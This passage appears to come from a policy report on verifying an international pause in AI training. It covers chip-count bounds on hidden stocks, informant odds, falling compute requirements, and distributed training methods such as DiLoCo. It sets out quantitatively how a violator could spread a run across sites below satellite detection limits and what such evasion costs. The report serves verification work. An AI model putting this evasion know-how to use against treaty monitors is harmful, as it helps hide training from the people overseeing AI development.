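Public researchers have been locating AI computing capacity quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's total. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the catalog had more than 60 sites and about 27% of the total. Epoch AI currently estimates the share at 46% (90% interval 30% to 79%).

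The unmapped amount has probably grown even though the mapped share has tripled, because the world has been adding chips quickly. In late 2025, about 12.5 million H100e were missing from the catalog. If about 40 million are now running, the central estimate leaves roughly 22 million unmapped.

Most of the gap comes from how Epoch AI chooses its sites. It prioritizes the largest ones, concentrates on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. The 96 sites average 157 MW of IT power, about 16 times the suggested detection limit of 10 MW, so the catalog provides little evidence of how well anyone can find sites that small.

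Much of the unmapped capacity also has a known owner, since five American companies own over 70% of the world's total. They don't publish every address, but a government could order them to provide a list. Addresses are therefore usually missing because nobody has asked the owners for them. The catalog can't show how much of the remainder, if any, is secret.

### How missing chips limit the size of a hidden cluster

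Chip counts can set a limit on hidden capacity without any search:

Largest possible hidden stock = chips produced − chips that inspectors have found or confirmed destroyed

Koopmanschap and Barten make a rough version of this calculation, starting from the 4.5 million H100e that the ownership ledger doesn't assign to named companies. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of these, so no hidden cluster could be larger than that.

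This limit is too loose to verify any of the four proposals. A million H100e could reach even 10^27 FLOP in about 15 days. The ledger's total of 20.2 million is also an estimate, and a 5% error would add or remove another million H100e.

The calculation assumes that chips with a known owner aren't hidden. This is reasonable when an honest government is watching the company that owns them, but not when the company and its government are working together. In that case, inspectors would have to see the chips themselves rather than rely on ownership records.

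Some chips will seem to be missing only because installation takes time. Epoch AI estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were running. A verifier who compared sales with working data centers would have found about 4 million missing even if nobody had hidden any.

If the stock is 40 million H100e, ruling out a hidden cluster of 10,000 by counting alone would require accounting for all but one in 4,000. Serial numbers and inspections could come much closer to that precision than financial estimates can. A less precise count is still useful, because missing chips are dangerous mainly if someone has gathered enough of them or can link them together.

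### People who might talk

A secret project needs people as well as chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues count the contributors that companies listed for three well-known models. The last two columns show the chance that at least one person would report a violation, assuming for illustration that each independently had a 1% chance of doing so.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Chance of a report from the core group | Chance from all contributors |
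|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 | 57% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 | 89% | 99.5% |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The real number of potential witnesses is higher, because these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centers, and GPT-4's list leaves out Microsoft's staff. Making a site harder to photograph may also require specialist contractors for unusual construction, and their employees could talk too. Baker and colleagues believe a determined state could defeat satellite imagery, but they still find it useful because defeating it usually takes more people.

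The chance that someone reports a site falls sharply if a government chooses a small, loyal group and watches it closely. If each of 20 people has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is only about 2%. People's decisions also aren't really independent, because one arrest could frighten everyone else into silence. Smaller sites employ fewer people too, though developing a model doesn't necessarily take fewer researchers when the building is smaller.

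Intelligence agencies can recruit informants or break into computer systems rather than wait for someone to come forward. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. Baker and colleagues prefer to leave spying to states, since few governments would welcome an international agency with that power. Smaller countries could rely partly on the United States and China to watch each other. But an agency may refuse to show its evidence, and other countries may not believe a rival's accusation without it.

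*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as highly feasible within a year. Such sources are probably the best way to find a site too small for satellites to detect. But nobody can reliably estimate the smallest site they would detect, so a lack of reports from informants is weak evidence that no site exists.

### How quickly the size that matters is falling

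As better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, smaller undeclared sites become dangerous. The MIRI researchers cite a threefold reduction per year, which is at the low end of the estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) that run up to sixtyfold.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found the compute needed to reach a given performance fell two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found a median reduction of about tenfold a year, but its estimates ranged from 2 to 400, and it describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Its headline figure of 60× depends on subjective weights, and its median estimate was 16×.

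A reasonable working estimate is that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold to tenfold a year, though the evidence doesn't rule out a faster rate. The next table starts with the 40,000 H100e that can now perform 10^27 FLOP in a year and shows how many could train an equally capable model later.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time until 10,000 H100e is enough |
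|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 13,000 | 4,400 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 4,000 | 400 | 7 months |
| 60 times | 670 | 11 | 4 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates and with no concealment, outside detection alone would stop being enough for the 10^27 proposals in little more than a year.

Small secret projects might gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from a new model design (the transformer) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help larger training runs more, so a developer with few chips benefits less. However, the argument relies partly on extrapolation and doesn't cover the reinforcement learning methods that became important later. A pause would also slow the discovery of new methods if it stopped the experiments behind them.

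More efficient chips also make undeclared sites harder to find, because the detection limit depends on power and the same computing needs less of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the growth in chip performance per watt at about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could hold four times as much computing capacity after three years. But this matters only if hidden sites can get the new chips. If inspectors track every chip from the factory, an undeclared site has to keep using its old ones, although its researchers can still adopt better training methods.

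## Training spread across several sites

A violator could spread 40,000 H100e across several sites. Training this way is harder than training at one site, but large companies and volunteer networks have both done it. The same methods could let a violator keep each undeclared site too small for outsiders to detect.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy discussions often confuse a big company linking its own clusters with volunteers pooling their chips over the internet, though the two cases are very different. In an intermediate case, an organization trains across many medium-sized data centers over their existing connections.

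### Who trains across sites now

Microsoft has the best-documented network of large campuses. In November 2025 it announced that dedicated fiber-optic cables connected its new Fairwater data center in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the distance at roughly 700 miles. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites working on a single training job and lists OpenAI among its users, but doesn't name a model trained at both sites. Microsoft didn't finish the Wisconsin data center until June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). The announcement is therefore good evidence that Microsoft was building such a network, but weak evidence of what OpenAI has trained on it.

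Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several data center buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. Epoch AI suspects the buildings were close together, perhaps on one campus. The same article reports that Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart in May 2025.

Training across medium-sized data centers over existing connections is still experimental, as far as is publicly known. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

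The public training runs over the internet have used few computers. Prime Intellect trained its 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 nodes (separate sets of chips) with eight H100s each. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a 72-billion-parameter model, which was still the largest published run of this kind in May 2026. The run combined updates from at most 20 nodes at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s. Eight B200s amount to about 18 H100e, so the MIRI draft treaty would have required the owner of each node to register it.

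### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to split a run across sites is to have them combine their results after every step, as the chips in a single cluster do. A slow link between sites then leaves every chip waiting.

Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and the sites send two bytes per parameter over a 25 Gbit/s link. The MIRI draft uses that speed as a cutoff because it is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center.

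10^12 parameters × 2 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 16,000 gigabits

16,000 gigabits ÷ 25 Gbit/s = 640 seconds

Epoch AI estimates that each step of a very large run would take about five seconds of computing. If a 640-second exchange followed each step, the chips would be computing less than 1% of the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, took about 235,000 steps. That many exchanges would take almost five years.

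Companies with dedicated fiber can avoid the problem by buying a much faster link. Epoch AI's design for a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run uses links of 6 million Gbit/s between neighboring sites. Sending the same 16,000 gigabits would take about 3 milliseconds, plus 24 milliseconds for the signals to travel around a 4,800-kilometer ring.

### Training with fewer exchanges

The alternative is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, each site starts a round with the same model and trains alone for many steps. It then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to find the change. The sites average these changes and apply the result to the model they all started from, adding some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site starts the next round with the updated model.

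According to Epoch AI, sites can train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance. At five seconds a step, the trillion-parameter run would compute for 2,500 seconds and then spend 640 seconds on the exchange, so its chips would work about 80% of the time.

Later methods reduce the waiting further. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into pieces and sends them one at a time while training continues. It also sends each change as a 4-bit number, which would cut the 640 seconds to 160.

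The Covenant-72B run used a method called SparseLoCo, in which each node sends only the largest 1/64 of its changes to the model. Each change is sent as a 2-bit value with its position. The node keeps the remainder and adds it to later updates. This reduces the data 146-fold compared with sending every change as a 32-bit number. At that ratio, an update for a trillion-parameter model would be about 220 gigabits, which a 25 Gbit/s link could carry in nine seconds.

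*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest version of DiLoCo, in which sites don't have to wait for each other. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. If a site breaks down, the others continue, and it catches up when it returns. The researchers also combined two generations of Google's chips in one run without making the model worse, so a developer can add old chips to new ones.

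Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because most of the chips only generate attempts at tasks. In many setups, these chips can work with a model that is two to five updates out of date. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 coordinated more than 800 nodes in this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The company went back to a centralized cluster for the larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

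### How much efficiency is lost

Training across several sites is less efficient because chips wait while the sites exchange updates. The sites' copies of the model also diverge between exchanges, so the model learns less from the same amount of computing.

Nodes now spend fairly little time waiting for synchronization. INTELLECT-1's nodes computed for 38 minutes and then took about 8 to synchronize, so they were computing 82% of the time. Covenant-72B's nodes computed for 20 minutes and then took 70 seconds to exchange updates, so they were computing 94.5% of the time.

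The 70 seconds reported for Covenant is hard to reconcile with the stated download speed. Lidin and colleagues say that nodes downloaded at no more than 500 megabits per second. At the stated compression, each node's update would be about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at that speed would take about ten minutes. The reported time would make sense if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which are eight times larger. In that case, the run needed much faster connections than most homes have, and it is weaker evidence that ordinary internet links are enough.

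The loss in learning is harder to measure. Epoch AI, citing a 2025 study of DiLoCo, reports that going from one node to eight hurts learning about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 nodes, training the same model would take six times as much compute.

The results in Google's 2026 paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, look better. Models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. In simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth instead of 198. The benchmark scores may be compatible with a 1.5-fold difference in compute, which can have little effect on an average test score. The paper compares the methods only on models of up to 9 billion parameters, mostly with eight groups of chips, so it provides little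 evidence about training across hundreds of sites.

Lidin and colleagues tested the main models trained over the internet alongside LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster and released in 2023. The training compute figures in the table are calculated from parameter and token counts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute, FLOP | MMLU score |
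|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B matched LLaMA-2-70B on this test with little more than half the compute, though it did worse on several others. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading training across sites, because Covenant AI had newer data and methods. Covenant-72B's training run used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4's.

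### How far multi-site training could scale

Epoch AI's two analyses reach different conclusions because they concern different developers. For large companies, Epoch finds that the distance between sites is barely an obstacle. Its hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run uses 23 American sites near gas power plants with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each. The run would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen the run by at most five days.

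Spreading training across several sites would ease a serious constraint, the limit on how much power one place can supply. Epoch AI notes that requests for grid connections above 200 MW take more than 55 months. Microsoft says it trains in more than one region because of the availability of land and power. But using several sites doesn't reduce the total demand for electricity, and it requires more permits, more complicated software and more links that can fail. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single campuses they can and to spread out mainly for runs above 10 gigawatts.

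The main obstacle for networks of volunteers and small companies is getting enough chips. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in these networks' largest training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. At those rates, the networks would need about five and a half years to catch up.

Epoch AI doubts that training runs over the internet can keep growing as quickly as they have. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and an AI network worth as much could support a training run of around 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Based on these comparisons, Epoch AI considers a frontier-scale run over the internet technically feasible but unlikely this decade.

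That forecast is less reassuring for a pause than it sounds, because an agreement would set a fixed ceiling that an internet run could break without catching up with the frontier. If the 20-fold growth continued from Covenant-72B, public runs would pass 10^25 FLOP after about a year and 10^27 after two and a half. A government that had hidden a large stock of chips before the agreement began would already have overcome the main obstacle.

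### What site-by-site monitoring misses

When a training run can be spread across several sites, a limit on each site does not limit the whole run. A year-long run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 40,000 H100e and 40 MW at one site. Spreading it over eight sites, with the 1.5-fold efficiency loss given above, would raise the total to 60,000 H100e and 60 MW, but each site would need only 7.5 MW. Outside searches have trouble finding sites below about 10 MW, so they could miss the run if it were spread over eight sites, even though they would probably detect it at one.

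Satellite images can't reveal the connection between sites. Pictures of the Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta would show two large data centers, but no sign that they were training the same model.

A power meter at each site would lose less information. With DiLoCo, the chips within a site still exchange updates after every step, so their power draw should rise and fall as it does in ordinary training. But the swings would be smaller at a smaller site, and nobody appears to have tested the available detection software on a multi-site run.

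Regulators can count linked sites as one cluster, but then they have to define a link. In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring reports on clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second (about 50,000 H100s) and were connected at over 300 Gbit/s. The eight-site run exceeds the computing threshold in total, but its sites could use links far slower than 300 Gbit/s, so the rule would have treated them as eight separate clusters, each too small to report.

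The MIRI draft has a broader definition. It counts chips together if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 Gbit/s join them, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition covers DiLoCo at any link speed. The American export rule of November 2026 also counts linked data centers together, but its application depends on what the exporter knows. Under any of these rules, a verifier who found one small site would still have to prove that it belonged to something larger.

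### MIRI's memory limit

In April 2026 MIRI concluded that its draft treaty had "a sort of loophole". The draft measured clusters only by computing speed, so a violator could train on many nodes, each below the draft's limit of 16 H100e, and if inspectors found one, deny that it was part of a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a second limit, which requires any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to be registered.

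Memory matters because each node in a DiLoCo run normally holds a complete copy of the model. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a node could stay under the speed limit and still hold a large model. Under the new memory limit, a violator would have to train a smaller model or split each copy among several nodes, either of which wastes computing power. MIRI estimated that the change would nearly double a violator's costs and require five times as many nodes.

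Those figures came from a simulator, and MIRI published them before the full report was ready. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), released on May 28, still estimates about five times as many nodes, but puts the increase in cost at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The April cost figure was for "frontier-scale" models in general, so the two may not measure quite the same thing. The lower figure has a fuller published method.

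Rahman also estimates how much a violator would have to spend on hardware to reach three compute thresholds in up to two years of training. The last column gives the compute an ordinary cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

| Threshold | FLOP | Hardware cost | Equivalent in an ordinary cluster, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
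| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The violator gets steadily less for each dollar as the run grows. The hypothetical site with 200,000 H100e, whose servers and networks cost about $4.5 billion, could perform 10^26 FLOP in a week. A hidden network costing nearly as much could need two years to perform as many, and its model would be about as good as one trained with a fifth of that compute.

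The numbers in Rahman's report don't support its conclusion that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed threshold and match current frontier models. Its results stop at 10^26 FLOP, below the 10^27 ceilings in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is roughly the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, not that of a current frontier model. The argument is much stronger against low limits, which a violator could break with little money and few nodes.

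Even these estimates are uncertain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The simulator assumes that the violator has unlimited fresh training data and that no node finishes late, which makes violations look easier than they would be. But Rahman's original assumption of 16-fold compression of the updates made violations look too hard, and Rahman raised it to 150-fold after the Covenant-72B results.

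### What remains visible

Spreading a run across several sites makes each site smaller but increases the total number of chips, which strengthens the evidence from chip counts. A verifier who knew that 60,000 H100e were missing would be just as worried whether they were in one building or eight. The run also uses more power in total. EIA's proposed annual survey would cover data centers down to 1 MW, so the operator would have to report all eight sites or break another law.

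Network links are useful evidence only for the largest runs. A company that connects campuses with dedicated fiber has to buy or lay the cables, get permits and install switches at each end. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in the United States in a year. Low-communication training needs no such construction, and its encrypted traffic would be very hard to distinguish from other internet traffic. At declared sites, however, inspectors could tap the outgoing cables and ask the owner to explain regular exchanges with other data centers.

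Rahman rates the main ways of preventing a hidden network. These ratings are judgments rather than test results.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
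| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Each additional site also needs a building, equipment and people to maintain it. If investigators had an independent 10% chance of finding each of eight sites, they would have a 57% chance of finding at least one. That site's records or connections might lead them to the others. But training with Google's newest method can continue after losing a site, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time. Inspecting eight sites would use eight of the 20 challenge inspections that the MIRI draft allows in each country per year.

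MIRI lists whistleblowers as one of several ways to expose a hidden network. It thinks a violator would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of nodes and could never be sure they would all keep quiet. That may be true of a very large run, but 40 H100e can reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a year, and a violator could split them among a handful of nodes and have two or three people look after them.

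## How the scarcest input affects verification

A violator who needs only 40 H100e is unlikely to run short of power, chips or money. Larger developers often run short of at least one, and the shortage affects what a verifier can learn from outside.

An input binds when only more of that input would allow more training. If a company has chips in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection, power binds, because buying more chips wouldn't let the company do more training.

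### Power, chips and capital compared

The ratings in this table are judgments, based on the error rates and cases described earlier.

| Test | Power | Chips | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Good for large sites, since Epoch AI has mapped about 46% of world capacity; poor below about 10 MW | Good, since few factories make the chips; weaker for chips made in China | Good for listed American companies, which must publish accounts; poor for private companies and states |
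| Precision | Moderate, since estimates of a site's IT power are usually within a factor of 1.4 | Good for totals, which came within 15% of Nvidia's own figures; poor for locations | Good for dollars, which auditors check; poor for computing, since totals include buildings and other servers |
| Delay | Almost none for meters; weeks or months between sharp images | Months for public estimates; days for factory records | About four weeks after a quarter ends, though some contracts appear sooner |
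| Resistance to concealment | High for large sites, because the heat has to go somewhere; low for small ones | Moderate, since factories are hard to hide but smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips | Moderate for listed companies, which would have to fool auditors and lenders; low for states with secret budgets |
| Cooperation needed | None for satellite images; a utility's for meter readings | None for rough totals; the owners' for locations | None for public filings; legal access for invoices |

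The catalog behind the 46% figure generally includes an American site only if it will eventually reach about 100 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

### What limits growth in the United States

Electricity is the most obvious problem for American developers. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a transmission line in an advanced economy can take four to eight years to build. Waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. OpenAI has warned that an "electron gap" with China threatens America's lead. The company has a reason to stress the problem because it wants the government to speed up power plant construction, but xAI's decision to install its own turbines in Memphis and Southaven suggests that the delays are real.

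So far, these delays have slowed growth rather than stopped it. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Capacity has grown faster mainly because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Chips are also in short supply. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) describes growing bottlenecks in memory and packaging. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) reports that AI's demand for high-bandwidth memory is causing shortages in other industries. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, TSMC said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion this year on expansion, but its customers were still asking for more.

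If power were the only limit, we would expect companies to order fewer chips or to store large numbers of them. No public source appears to count chips that are idle for lack of power. The 4 million H100e sold but not yet running at the end of 2025 equal about one quarter's sales. Chips usually take about that long to enter use, so this backlog is not evidence of a stockpile.

Money seems to be less of a constraint, at least for the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the program. Broadcom or Google, which benefit from the deals as suppliers, had promised to cover part of any losses on most of this debt. Investors still lent $4.5 billion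 without Broadcom's support, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%.

In an article about a panel of executives from three AI chip rental companies, The Information came to the opposite conclusion and called capital the main bottleneck. Both could be right, since a smaller company may not have a supplier willing to guarantee its debts. Even the largest companies have less cash to spare than before. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter.

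Liu (2026), in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*, reports that research firms at an October industry forum named power, construction speed, immature technology and funding as obstacles. The evidence doesn't show that any single input is the bottleneck across the United States. One can reasonably infer that power largely determines when a particular site can open, while memory and packaging limit how many chips all sites can get in total.

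### What limits growth in China

There is clear evidence that chips are the scarcest input in China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, McGuire wrote that China generates at least as much electricity as the United States. American cloud companies were spending about seven times as much as Chinese ones on AI data centers, which McGuire attributed mainly to the Chinese companies being unable to get enough chips.

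News from this autumn fits that explanation. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China, according to Shilov (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

Epoch AI identifies HBM as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million H100e for Nvidia. Only about 320,000 of Huawei's chips will be 950DTs, so DeepSeek's order alone would take half of them. Epoch AI expects the main limit to start shifting by 2028 from memory to the weak performance of each chip, as Chinese factories make more memory.

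A rough calculation supports the view that power isn't limiting Huawei. If its 2026 chips use as much power per H100e as those at Horinger, they would need just under 2 gigawatts in total. China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, or 300 a year on average. Two-thirds of that is supposed to come from renewable sources, which don't run all the time, but the new capacity would still far exceed what the chips need.

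### How each shortage would affect a verifier

No published study appears to have tested how a shortage affects verification, so the consequences have to come from inference.

When power is scarce, a developer can't add much working capacity without building substations, power lines or generators, which outsiders can often see. But unpowered chips can accumulate in warehouses, where they use no electricity and give off no heat, so a verifier who watched only power would miss them. Companies have little reason to store chips that lose value quickly, though a government preparing to leave an agreement might accept the loss. It might be able to put the chips to use quickly, since Epoch AI estimates that the IT power at Colossus 2 rose from 239 to 946 MW in eight months.

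When fewer chips are made, the same number of missing chips is a larger share of output. The 40,000 H100e that could perform 10^27 FLOP in a year are about 4.5% of Huawei's estimated 2026 output, but less than 0.2% of Nvidia's. A 4.5% gap would be obvious in accurate factory records, but outside estimates are too uncertain to reveal it. Epoch AI's median estimate puts Huawei's output just below 4% of Nvidia's, but the upper end of its range is 6%.

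Factory records also have to identify the real customer. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, explain that TSMC had officially made such chips for another Chinese company, Sophgo. Engineers who took a Huawei chip apart found that its silicon matched Sophgo's. TSMC says it followed all the rules. Its production totals could have been accurate even though the chips were going to the wrong company.

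China's HBM shortage suggests that inspectors could count memory as well as processors. However, Epoch AI thinks half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower, more common type of memory. An inspector who counted only HBM would miss those chips, and MIRI's proposed memory limit would need a broader definition to cover them.

When capital is scarce, developers have to show lenders what they are buying. Anthropic's lenders are releasing the money for its Google chips in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they need evidence of each delivery. The financing for Lake Mariner, one of Anthropic's data centers, covers 378 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) estimates that 210 MW was operating there at the end of October. A verifier with the loan records could compare what the lenders had paid for with what was running.

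A state can avoid this scrutiny by paying for a site itself, and one with 40,000 H100e would cost only about $1.3 billion.

When no input is scarce, the verifier can't tell from any single input how large a run the developer will carry out. The developer's chips still set an upper bound, but it could choose to train far below that bound, as OpenAI did in 2024. The verifier then needs evidence of how the developer is using its chips.

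### How chip efficiency changes the power trace

The same amount of computing can need very different amounts of power. The table's power and computing figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and the last column is calculated from them. The figures for the second site come from its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).

| Site | Main chips | IT power | Computing capacity, H100e | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
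| Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.8 kW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.3 kW |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| Lake Mariner | Google TPUv7 | 210 MW | 293,000 | 0.72 kW |

Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as Colossus 2. Most of this difference comes from the chips. According to Blablová and Rahman, Nvidia's B200 performs about twice as many 16-bit operations per unit of energy as Huawei's 910C.

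A country limited to weaker chips would therefore find it harder to hide the same training run. Using 40,000 H100e would take 84 MW of IT power with Horinger's hardware, but only 34 MW with Colossus 2's. The difference matters even more for the run of 60,000 H100e spread over eight sites. Each site would need about 16 MW with Huawei's chips but only about 6 MW with Nvidia's, which is below the suggested detection limit of 10 MW.

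SemiAnalysis argues that accepting less efficient hardware makes sense for a country with plenty of electricity. Such hardware would also make the country's data centers easier to find, because they would draw more power for the same amount of computing. But a verifier shouldn't assume that a hidden Chinese site uses Huawei's chips, because China also has smuggled chips, mostly Nvidia's, equivalent to several hundred thousand H100s.

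Partly filled racks don't explain Horinger's high power per chip. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from the cooling equipment that four buildings there could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's directory expects 216 MW once all four are running, which is 76% of that capacity and matches the reported share of occupied racks. Epoch AI has therefore reduced both the power and the number of chips to allow for empty racks. Filling them would raise both figures together and leave the ratio at about 2.1 kW per chip.

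Empty racks limit what satellite images can show, because the cooling equipment is there whether or not the racks are full. The full 286 MW divided by the 104,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects in the four buildings is about 2.8 kW per H100e.

The number and type of chips are a larger source of uncertainty. Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for Horinger. If its IT power is 170 MW, the ratio could range from 1.2 to 4.7 kW per H100e, though even the lowest value is above the estimate for Colossus 2. In November, Epoch AI revised its estimate of which chips were at another Huawei site, in Wuhu. The revision lowered the site's estimated computing capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e but changed its estimated power by only 1%.

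The power trace could soon shrink further, since Nvidia claims that its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell.

### Why a pause changes which input to watch

These shortages limit growth, but a pause also has to cover chips that are already installed. Those chips have their memory, and most have a power connection. A shortage of HBM doesn't stop Huawei from using Horinger, and a long wait for new grid connections doesn't slow Colossus 2.

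If the world has about 40 million H100e, the 40,000 needed to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year are only 0.1% of the total. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing capacity isn't used for frontier AI, so a verifier would also have to consider chips that the leading developers don't control.

The input that limited growth may be the wrong one to watch. In the United States, a verifier could use records of new grid connections to predict where data centers will open in 2028, but not to tell whether an existing one is training a forbidden model. In China, the verifier would still need to count chips, but would first need to know where the existing ones are, rather than how much memory Huawei can buy next year. In both countries, registering installed chips and monitoring their use would be more urgent than forecasting new capacity.

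New production would matter more if the pause lasted and factories kept making chips. If the agreement also stopped chip production, power use would be easier to interpret, because owners could no longer replace old chips with newly made, more efficient ones. An unexplained rise in electricity use at a data center would then more likely mean that its owner was running existing chips harder or had switched on chips from storage.
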